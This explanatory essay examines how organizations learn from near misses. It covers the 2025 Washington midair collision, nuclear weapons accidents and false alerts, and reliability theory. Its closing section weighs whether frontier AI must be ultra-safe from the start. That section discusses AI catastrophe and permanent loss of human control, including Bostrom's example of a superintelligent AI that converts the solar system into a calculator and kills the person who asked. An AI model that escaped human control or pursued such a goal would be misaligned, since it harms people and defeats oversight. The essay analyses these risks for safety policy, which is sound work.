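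Nobody routinely counted these encounters before the crash. Analysts at the data pool produced the radar count in the weeks afterward, at the NTSB's request. The written reports were also easy to overlook. About one in every 1,900 of the controllers' compulsory reports described a close call with a helicopter.

The FAA monitored collision risk at airports, but its analyses had not singled out Washington. They combined all the traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. One common measure is the rate at which collision-avoidance systems order pilots to climb or descend. Near Washington, the rate was 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems give no such orders below 900 feet, and planes landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4 at about 300 feet, so this measure could not have recorded a near miss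 where the aircraft collided.

Another FAA system automatically scanned radar data and flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near mid-air collision.

The Army knew even less. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but the programme had no funding. Army pilots hardly used the near-miss database, and the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Radar data later showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along that stretch of Route 4 over 13 months had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

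Confidentiality made some of this worse. Airlines and pilots share data because they trust that outsiders will not see it, and even the NTSB needs permission to use the pooled data. The programmes had been very good at informing airlines of their own mistakes, but much worse at informing the other operator in a near miss. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in airliners. When one of them found out, it changed its procedures.

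### Why the route stayed where it was

Pilots had complained for decades. The New Atlantis recounts that reports to NASA in 1991 and 1993 both called the situation "an accident waiting to happen", and that a pilot wrote in 2013 that events that would cause alarm at other airports had become common at this one. In April 2024, a pilot who had just flown over a helicopter about 300 feet below suggested timing planes and helicopters so that they would not cross.

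After a near miss in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet, controllers in the tower formed a working group, which recommended moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway 33 approach. According to Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), an NTSB investigator said that the FAA chose not to move the route. Members of the group could not recall a formal answer, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government. The NTSB could find no record of the requests or the replies.

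The group later made a more modest proposal. It used the FAA's automatic radar reports to identify three "hotspots" where helicopters and planes were most likely to collide, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The 2025 collision happened at one of them. The proposal reached the FAA's charting office in 2023, together with changes to the helicopter zones that were meant to reduce noise. The office made the zone changes but rejected the hotspots, because the FAA used that term only for places on the ground and the chart's specification did not include them.

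The FAA directors who could approve a new route were also required to review the chart every year, but the FAA could not produce a record of any such review. This is probably the most important failure, because a review would have required someone with authority to look at the route even if no report had reached them.

The airport was also under pressure to handle more flights. Its annual airline take-offs and landings rose from about 175,000 in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024, and controllers described a habit of "making it work". A retired safety specialist told investigators that managers had discouraged reports because the reports made the tower look bad, though controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns. The New Atlantis argues that the FAA was not entirely free to choose, because Congress approved the extra flights and the military and other agencies wanted helicopter access.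 Those constraints may explain why moving the route was difficult, but not why the FAA would not put a warning on the chart.

### What has changed since

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also banned landings on runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. It has since removed the rest of Route 4 and added "cautionary areas" to the helicopter chart, which serve much the same purpose as the hotspots it had rejected.

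In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked for an agreed definition of close encounters, a public database of where these encounters happen, and a system for promptly telling everyone involved. It also repeated a request it had been making since 2008, that the FAA require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In a simulation of the collision, alerts based on this equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

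Progress on these recommendations has been mixed. The NTSB found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In (Airways, *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*). In July 2026 the House and Senate still had competing safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The Washington Post's *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (2026) described slow progress six months after the recommendations.

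Near misses at the airport have also continued. On 4 August 2026 a plane took off as the president's helicopter was approaching, and the FAA opened an investigation (WTOP News, *Investigators look at why a plane was allowed to take off*, 2026). Skores reported that aircraft were still getting too close together despite the changes (*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*, 2026). In November the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned of continuing risks and called for stronger oversight and a study of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, 2026).

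### Why near misses reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organizations fail to learn from near misses because people judge them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguished this feeling from the risk calculated from statistics. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same failure data but withheld information about near misses from a comparison group, to test whether that information changed people's decisions.

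A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. When people think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimate the danger of the next hazardous situation and take more risks, according to the abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. The study's title refers to near misses that "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions, so a near miss need not reassure people.

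Feeling somewhat safer after many near misses can be reasonable. If each of the 85 closest encounters at Washington had carried a one-in-ten chance of a collision, the chance of getting through them all would have been about one in 8,000, so the risk per encounter was almost certainly lower than one in ten. But by the rule of three, 85 safe outcomes are still compatible with a risk as high as one in 28 per encounter. At 26 such encounters a year, that would mean nearly one collision a year.

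Counting more encounters doesn't make the record more reassuring. For the 15,214 wider encounters, the upper limit falls to about one collision per 5,000 encounters, but there were about 180 times as many of them, so the limit is again nearly one collision a year, because both calculations rest on the same 39 months without a collision. Even a record covering the 39 years after the FAA published the first helicopter chart in 1986 would be compatible with one collision every 13 years, and traffic was lighter for much of that time.

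The Space Shuttle shows how this kind of reassurance can build up inside an organization. Since the start of the programme, hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings in the joints of its booster rockets without destroying a Shuttle. The day before Challenger's last launch in 1986, an engineer warned that the weather was far colder than the boosters were designed for. NASA launched anyway, and a joint failed. Pieces of foam had also repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the Shuttle. After foam struck Columbia in 2003, managers considered asking the crew to inspect the damage on a spacewalk. They decided against it, partly because Shuttles had survived earlier strikes, and Columbia broke up on its return.

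Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People first regard an event as dangerous, then as abnormal but not proven to be dangerous, then as something they have always lived with, and finally as normal. The Space Shuttle was never close to ultra-safe, so its history shows that people can discount near misses even when accidents are fairly likely. In an ultra-safe system, this habit can last much longer before an accident corrects it.

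Many of the pilots and controllers who saw the near misses at Washington were alarmed and said so. The Army's pilots, however, had mostly come to believe that the route's altitude limit kept them clear of landing planes. One who had flown Route 4 about 200 times told investigators that a conflict with a plane landing on runway 33 had "never even crossed his mind". The experiments may help explain that confidence, but they don't explain why an organization did nothing after its own staff had recognised a danger and told it what to change.

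### Was the warning obvious only in hindsight?

The New Atlantis, though highly critical of the FAA, gives the best reasons for doubting that officials should have known of the danger. People mostly hear about the warnings that come true, but safety officials receive many others and cannot act on all of them. And a system that loses an airliner every 50 years would look much like one that loses an airliner every five until the accidents happened.

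The statistics support this objection. An official who ranked airports by collision-avoidance orders would have had little reason to start with Washington. Anyone reading 172,518 compulsory reports could have found dozens of other worrying patterns. Nobody could have predicted the year of the collision, or even shown that one was likely within a decade.

The controllers gave a specific warning that named the route and the runway and suggested two remedies. They had marked only three places on the chart, so the FAA did not have to pick this one out of hundreds. There was also evidence that did not depend on counting incidents, because the 75-foot gap follows from the route's altitude limit and the planes' descent angle, both of which the FAA had set. An engineer could have compared that gap with the permitted altitude error in an afternoon.

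Hindsight therefore makes the collision look more predictable than it was, but the flaw in the route was already there. The incident totals were a poor guide, as they were on Norwegian railways, whereas the controllers had found the problem by closely examining a single near miss in 2013.

### What acting on the warning would have cost

More than 100 airports had alert rates similar to or higher than Washington's, so a rule requiring the FAA to investigate all of them would have taken a lot of resources. A rule based on route design would have taken far fewer. The FAA could have required a fix wherever the vertical gap between a published helicopter route and the landing path above it was smaller than the altitude error pilots were allowed.

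Few places could have met that description. The FAA had only nine helicopter charts for the whole country. Most of their routes had no published altitude, and only the Los Angeles and Baltimore–Washington charts set altitudes below 1,000 feet. Other routes could still have conflicted with planes, because controllers assign altitudes case by case. Within ten months of the collision, the FAA had audited every chart and listed 11 areas for updates, from New York to the Grand Canyon. That is a rough upper limit on the number of areas with a similar problem, since many of the updates may address something less serious. But Claims Journal reported that NTSB chair Homendy was not satisfied with the FAA's review of other risky locations, so the FAA may have missed some conflicts.

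At Washington, the least disruptive fix was to make helicopters wait whenever a plane was landing on runway 33. Only about 7% of the planes that landed from the south used that runway. The pilot who had flown Route 4 about 200 times had met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. If that was typical, the rule would have delayed about 26 of the 523 helicopter flights in 13 months, or two a month, probably by a few minutes each. Controllers already held helicopters there quite often, but they were not required to.

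Moving the route would have been more disruptive, because all 523 flights, including any by police and medical helicopters, would have had to go another way. It might also have created noise or security problems that outsiders cannot assess. The waiting rule had neither drawback. The FAA could also have checked within months whether the rule was working, because radar would have shown any helicopter that still passed under a landing plane.

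## Nuclear weapons: safety where the first accident could not be allowed

The Washington collision proved that the helicopter route was dangerous, and the FAA closed it. People who look after nuclear weapons cannot wait for an accident to reveal a fault, because even one accidental nuclear explosion would be unacceptable. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, there has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of US weapons. Sandia's engineers have learned how to prevent such an explosion only from tests and from lesser events, such as crashes and fires.

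### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the early years accidents were frequent, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years. In the late 1950s the military changed to weapons with the material already inside, which were ready sooner. From then on, safety in a crash depended on switches and other devices that were supposed to keep the weapon from arming.

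On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute, almost undamaged, after going through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. Weaver quotes a 1969 memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, who wrote that the break-up had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safeguards. The fourth was a simple switch in its "safe" position. On other flights, short circuits and crew mistakes had moved such switches to the armed setting.

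The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it had not gone as far towards exploding. But the shock of hitting the ground turned its switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The shock also broke the electrical contacts the switch needed to work.

Sandia's investigators found that cords attached to the bombs had pulled out their safety pins as the aircraft broke up. The Air Force was already removing these cords, and the investigators urged it to hurry. Robert McNamara, who had just become defense secretary, later said the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

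In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with the tanker refuelling it near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. US crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants, and in April they recovered a bomb that had fallen into the sea. The government already knew that a crash could do this, because the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned of it in 1958, but Palomares made the danger public. Engineers later introduced explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, but not every weapon has them because they are heavier and bulkier.

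Two years later another B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed and burned near the US air base at Thule in Greenland. The fire destroyed the bombs and contaminated the ice. The next day the United States permanently ended its round-the-clock flights of nuclear-armed bombers. This was probably the most effective safety measure of the period, because bombers on alert no longer risked breaking up in flight or colliding with a tanker.

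The political scientist Scott Sagan drew a different lesson from the Thule crash. The bomber's crew had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether a sudden silence meant an attack or a fault. Sagan pointed out in *Limits of Safety* that a crash onto the radar could have caused such a silence, so the flight that the military had added as a safeguard against false alarms also created a new way for one to happen.

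### One in a million, one in a billion

Until 1968, officials quoted probabilities without agreeing on what they covered. "One in a million" could refer to one weapon or the whole arsenal, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime. If it referred to one weapon, the chance for an arsenal of 10,000 was one in 100.

The early limits were also surprisingly loose. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the annual chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Another study's figures implied a one-in-five chance each decade that a hydrogen bomb loaded on a plane would go off.

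Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the letter of 14 March 1968 in which Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set stricter limits. They apply to the time before anyone has sent the signals that prepare a weapon for use:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, it must be no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed.

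Both limits are still in force, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. Normal conditions include a two-inch drop of a weapon's container, while accidents include plane crashes, lightning strikes and bullet impacts.

The National Security Archive gives a different version, in which the risk for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons could not exceed one in a million a year. The two versions match for 10,000 weapons that each serve for ten years. At one in a billion per weapon, their combined chance is one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in a million a year.

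Nobody could check these limits by counting accidents. Under the rule of three, confirming the limit for accidents would take three million crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion. The bombers at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule carried a total of ten bombs. Even if each bomb counts as a separate trial, ten trials without a nuclear explosion show only that the chance of one was probably below 26% per bomb.

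### Burning the parts

Sandia set up a safety department at about the same time, and its staff came to the same conclusion about the statistics. The accidents were too few, and the next one could always be different. So they began to burn and crush the components themselves.

The results shocked even the safety engineers, according to Weaver. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and blows forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the wreckage in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials. They could now produce as many near misses as they needed without any risk of a nuclear explosion.

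Within two years they had a new approach, which rests on four published principles:

- *Isolation*: a barrier keeps stray energy, such as lightning, away from the parts that could set off the weapon.
- *Incompatibility*: the weapon responds only to a signal so distinctive that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate it.
- *Inoperability*: in a severe fire or crash, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode fails before the barrier does.
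- *Independence*: the weapon has several protections that do not fail for the same reasons.

Inoperability works similarly to a household fuse, which protects the wiring from an overload whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable, so the electrician does not have to predict which will happen. The weapon's designers need to know that the essential part will fail at a lower temperature than the barrier. They can test that in a furnace without knowing how a fire will start.

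Independence allows engineers to claim a failure rate of one in a million accidents, because they can then multiply the failure rates of separate protections, as reactor analysts do. If two protections each fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents, about 6,000 successful tests could replace three million crashes.

But testing the protections separately cannot reveal a shared cause of failure, such as the tsunami that flooded the generators at Fukushima. Weaver acknowledges that independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex. The official figure therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on a judgement that nobody has overlooked a shared cause.

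### Hazard analysis and Leveson's case for it

Sandia's method is a form of hazard analysis, which looks for dangers in a design before an accident happens. The town with the chlorine tankers could use it too. Its engineers would start with the harm they most want to avoid, which is people in the hospital breathing chlorine. They would then list the situations that could lead to it, such as a loaded tanker on the junction while other traffic is moving, and ask how each could arise. A signal might fail, or the lights might work correctly but change while a long, slow tanker was still crossing.

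Leveson then ranks the ways to deal with the hazard. The best is to remove it, for example by sending the tankers along another road. If that is impossible, engineers should make the dangerous situation rarer, perhaps by holding all other traffic until the tanker has cleared the junction. The third option is to keep a crash from releasing the tanker's contents, for example by using a stronger tank. The last resort is to limit the damage, for example by letting the hospital shut its air vents.

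Her case for working this way is partly historical. She writes that she knows of no industry that relies only on investigating accidents, or even gives it priority over prevention. Early aircraft builders did learn by flying, crashing and fixing, because they had little science to go on. Chemical companies could learn from experience while their plants were small and changed slowly. After the Second World War the plants grew so quickly in size and complexity that learning from experience became too dangerous, and the companies had to analyse hazards in advance.

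She also argues that engineers can prevent accidents they have not imagined. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of lifeboats, which help passengers no matter why the ship sinks. They add that the cheapest and most effective measures often make a system simpler, while extra safeguards can introduce new dangers. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

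The history of nuclear weapons supports Leveson's ranking. Keeping the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon removed the hazard, and a 1987 Sandia history called the resulting safety almost absolute. The military gave up that safety for weapons that could be ready sooner, and engineers then spent decades on measures that Leveson ranks lower. Hazard analysis could have shown the generals what they were giving up, but not whether the extra readiness was worth it. A 1959 Sandia study said openly that with weapons on high alert, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

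The method also depends on knowing how materials behave. Before the tests, an engineer could have carefully analyzed a bomb in a fire and reached the wrong answer, because some of the basic assumptions were false.

### Twenty years to fix half the arsenal

Sandia's engineers had their new approach by about 1970. In 1990 only half of the weapons in the US arsenal had it.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, wrote to the government that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had safety problems and that the military should upgrade or retire them. In a history used by the National Security Archive (2022), William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, called the response "mostly delaying actions". He wrote that some defense officials reacted furiously to a briefing that included burned parts, because they took it as an attack on how they managed the arsenal.

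Officials had some real reasons to hesitate over safety upgrades. A nuclear weapon is supposed to work whenever the president orders it and never otherwise, and any device that prevents an accident can also prevent an intended explosion. Upgrades were also expensive, and new weapons would eventually replace the old ones.

A review in the mid-1970s found that analysts could not work out how unsafe a weapon would be in some kinds of accident. According to the 1987 Sandia history, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement were acceptable, partly because no accidental explosion had happened. This was a much weaker reason than their others, and NASA's managers reasoned in the same way about foam strikes on the Space Shuttle. Outside pressure led to a change in 1990. After Sandia's directors testified to Congress and *The Washington Post* reported on the problem, Defense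 Secretary Dick Cheney banned the Air Force from loading one of the missiles whose safety was in doubt onto bombers on peacetime alert.

### False warnings of attack

A nuclear weapon could also cause a catastrophe by working as intended after a false report of an attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated several such reports for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The warnings came from NORAD, the US and Canadian command that collects data from satellites and radars and passes its analysis to other command posts.

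When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events led to a second kind of call, which brought in senior commanders. They never held the final kind of call, which would have included the president.

One of the four alerts came on 9 November 1979, when simulated data got into NORAD's computers and appeared to show a mass attack. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The numbers kept changing, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Within minutes the officers concluded that the data was false, but a command aircraft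 in the Pacific still took off. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning recurred and the crews started their engines again.

The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display to show what it was sending.

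Afterwards NORAD added that display and removed the missile count from the routine message. The message change is a good example of what Leveson recommends, because it prevents false counts in the line checks whichever part fails. An engineer could have thought of it years earlier by asking what a single wrong digit would do. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* similarly argues for removing unnecessary complexity from the most important nuclear systems.

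The records did little to help prevent this. All 3,703 routine calls concerned things the sensors had picked up or changes to the sensors. Nobody kept a record of false messages from computers and communications equipment, although NORAD thought they happened two or three times a year. Such messages caused two of the four serious alerts. Declassified documents show that on 28 May, six days before the first June alert, displays at two command posts showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation but did not find the fault in time.

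Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, arguing that "the total system worked properly" because people had caught the computer's mistake. They were probably right that war was not close, since many more steps separate starting an engine from launching an attack. But the officers had three clues that the data was false: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and the command posts received different numbers. If the fault had sent the same believable number to everyone, the only clue would have been that the sensors showed nothing.

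Sagan was more pessimistic about what the military had learned. He argued that fear of blame discourages honest reports, secrecy keeps the details from people who could use them, and leaders like to present a near accident as proof that their safeguards work. He did not think the organizations were incompetent. He wrote that the problems reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety", in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

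GAO, Congress's auditor, found evidence supporting his view. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributed delays in a computer upgrade begun in 1968 to poor management. It also reported that the Air Force had failed to act effectively on earlier recommendations and had accepted a deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the large false alarms. In 1985 GAO testified that false events were still occurring and that it could find no sign of the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended. NORAD had fixed the faults that caused the alerts fairly quickly but was much slower to deal with the management problems behind them.

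### Can anyone manage trial without error?

Sagan's book also tested the theory of high-reliability organizations. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, argued in 1991 that such groups do manage trial without error. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that researchers in this field consider important: leaders put safety first, backups cover for failures, people close to a danger have the authority to act, and staff train constantly, study near misses and imagine how things could fail.

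The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposing view in his theory of normal accidents. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and in which trouble spreads too fast to stop. He thought people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, and that the high-reliability researchers were too optimistic because they chose easy cases. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The Washington collision fits this criticism because it happened where the permitted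 gap between aircraft was only about 75 feet.

The usual test for a high-reliability organization is also weak. Karlene Roberts, another researcher in this group, proposed asking how many times an organization could have had a catastrophe and did not. An organization qualifies if the answer is in the tens of thousands. But by the rule of three, 30,000 opportunities without a catastrophe show only that the risk is probably below one in 10,000 per opportunity.

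The worst nuclear weapons accident has never happened, which supports La Porte and Consolini only on the surface. Their theory says that nearly full technical knowledge makes such success possible, but the people in charge of the weapons did not have it. Through most of the 1960s they flew bombs whose behaviour in a fire they had misunderstood, so their success in those years cannot have come from such knowledge.

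Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, thought it was a mistake to demand trial without error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people usually find out whether something is safe by trying it. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it harmless prevents some accidents, but it also prevents discoveries that would make life safer and leaves old dangers in place. He preferred many small trials, with small errors, and a society that is good at recovering from them. He accepted that prevention makes sense when people understand a danger well and know how to stop it.

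The burned boards show that Wildavsky was right about the need for errors. Sandia's engineers believed their designs were safe until they saw parts fail. They could learn this without a nuclear explosion because they could test the parts separately. Wildavsky's preference for recovering afterwards is also hard to apply here. The 1959 Sandia study warned that other countries might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

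In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that every test and calculation rests on assumptions about what matters, and that some of those assumptions will be wrong in ways that only a real failure reveals. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost part of its roof over Hawaii because small cracks had joined up in a way that defeated a design meant to contain them. Downer argues that airliners are now extremely reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew them an enormous number of times, and investigators studied the crashes. A technology whose accidents are intolerable cannot go through that process, so nobody can have the same confidence in it.

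The world's airlines make enough flights in about four weeks to check a claim of one in a million, which supports his view. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety and control for about 30 years, agreed that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

Downer's argument limits how confident anyone can be in the figure of one in a million, but it does not show that the weapons are unsafe or that engineers cannot improve them. A switch that needs a distinctive signal is safer than one that a short circuit can operate, whatever the original risk was. The parts that matter most are also much simpler than an airliner, so assessing their safety requires fewer assumptions. Leveson's approach can therefore still make weapons safer, although it cannot prove how safe they are.

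### How much was luck?

The ten bombs in the three crashes are too few to show how large the risk was, but the details of the accidents are more informative. At Goldsboro the switch on the first bomb worked, and engineers install several safeguards so that one will be left if the others fail. To that extent the outcome was not luck. But the break-up of the aircraft had overcome the other three safeguards at once, so they were not independent, and the switch was of a type that had gone wrong on other flights. Luck played a clearer part with the second bomb. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke it, and nobody had designed the switch to fail in that way.

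The United States has depended less on luck since then. It stopped the airborne alert, and newer designs deal with the failures that the tests uncovered. According to Weaver, most participants at a 2012 workshop on the safety and security of US weapons were not greatly worried about the warheads. They were much more concerned about issues such as cyber security and command and control, which includes the warning systems.

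The role of luck is harder to judge in false warnings, because each one has been so different. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US military, makes this point about close calls in general. In 1995 Russia briefly considered whether a Norwegian research rocket might be an American nuclear attack. The rocket was real and the sensors had worked, so the checks that exposed the faulty chip in 1980 would not have shown whether it was an attack.

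## Whether catastrophic AI risk demands ultra-safe performance from the start

People knew that an accidental nuclear explosion would be unacceptable without having seen one. Researchers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that such systems cause mass death or that people permanently lose control of them, neither of which has happened. Some think developers have to prevent even the first catastrophe. Others expect smaller failures to come first and to teach developers most of what they need to know.

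### From irreversible failures to ultra-safety

The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons starts from the premise that some AI failures could be irreversible. After such a failure, nobody would be left to apply the lesson, or nobody would have the power to. Developers therefore have to prevent even the first such failure. Ultra-safe industries come closest to that standard, so on this argument AI has to perform like them from the start.

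In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, he wrote, but with existential risks there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". One of his examples was an AI far more intelligent than people that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

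In Bostrom's account, an outcome is a risk if people cannot rule it out with the knowledge they have, even if no one has shown that it is likely. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match skilled people at most intellectual work. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening the safeguards when problems appear. They reject this approach for severe harms, which they define as those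 big enough to significantly harm humanity.

Developers who act early have to choose safeguards before they have clear evidence of the danger, so some of their work will prove unnecessary or even harmful. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They compromise by preparing for dangers that could plausibly arise within the next few steps of AI progress and leaving more speculative ones for later.

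In the atmosphere example, physicists could rule out the disaster by calculation because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. To do the equivalent for AI, developers would have to analyse a finished model well enough to certify that it will never produce a dangerous output. Shah and colleagues wrote that the field was far from being able to do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that engineers can experiment on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but argue that the resulting methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They expect that system to differ from the weaker ones in ways nobody could have tested. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot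 reach for repairs after launch. They conclude that governments should stop the development of such systems, which Google DeepMind is building. Both sides rule out waiting for the catastrophe, and much of their disagreement is about how much people can learn about a stronger system from a weaker one.

Many AI catastrophes would leave survivors who could learn from them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, and "existential" for events that allow no recovery. A reply to Bostrom published by the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, argued that the loss of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the loss of everyone. This weakens the premise that a catastrophe would be irreversible, but it makes little difference to the conclusion that AI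 must be ultra-safe from the start, because 10% of the world's population is about 800 million people and no lesson could justify an experiment that affected so many.

### How small would the risk have to be?

An ultra-safe system has about one catastrophe per million exposures, but what counts as an exposure to AI is not obvious. If people had a billion conversations with AI systems every day, one catastrophe per million conversations would mean 1,000 catastrophes a day. For events that could harm everyone, it makes more sense to count years or new models as exposures.

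Shah and colleagues write that extinction is clearly severe in their sense and that a harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, is not. They propose no number and leave everything in between to society's tolerance for risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that regulators should set a maximum probability of catastrophe, as they do for nuclear plants, and make developers show that they meet it. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported a similar proposal from a former safety lead at OpenAI.

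Even a very low limit on the annual chance of extinction can allow considerable harm, because everyone is at risk. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance each year means 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-100-million chance means 80. Bostrom points out that the harm is far larger if people who would have lived later also count, so the right limit depends partly on ethics.

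The scope of the limit also matters. For nuclear weapons, "one in a million" could apply to one bomb or the whole arsenal. Suppose five companies each release two frontier models a year, and each model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. To keep the total below one in a million a year, each model's risk would have to be below one in ten million. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 30 million releases without a catastrophe.

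The actual record is four years long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as 53% a year. Almost nobody believes the risk was that high, but their confidence rests on what they know about the models and very little on the clean record. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, which will be able to do things earlier ones could not.

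The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They are probably right about the estimates, but a limit on risk can be useful even if nobody can verify that a system meets it. Engineers found real faults in nuclear weapons while trying to meet limits they could not verify.

### The case for learning from use

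OpenAI has instead defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger AI systems and correcting problems as use reveals them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which was public by March 2025, says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If that were true, earlier systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially held back.

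OpenAI later came to see the first AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. In that case, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing a model helps safety because users try things that no tester would think of, and the rest of society gets time to adapt. OpenAI added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model became too risky, it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools and other technologies that the model had developed.

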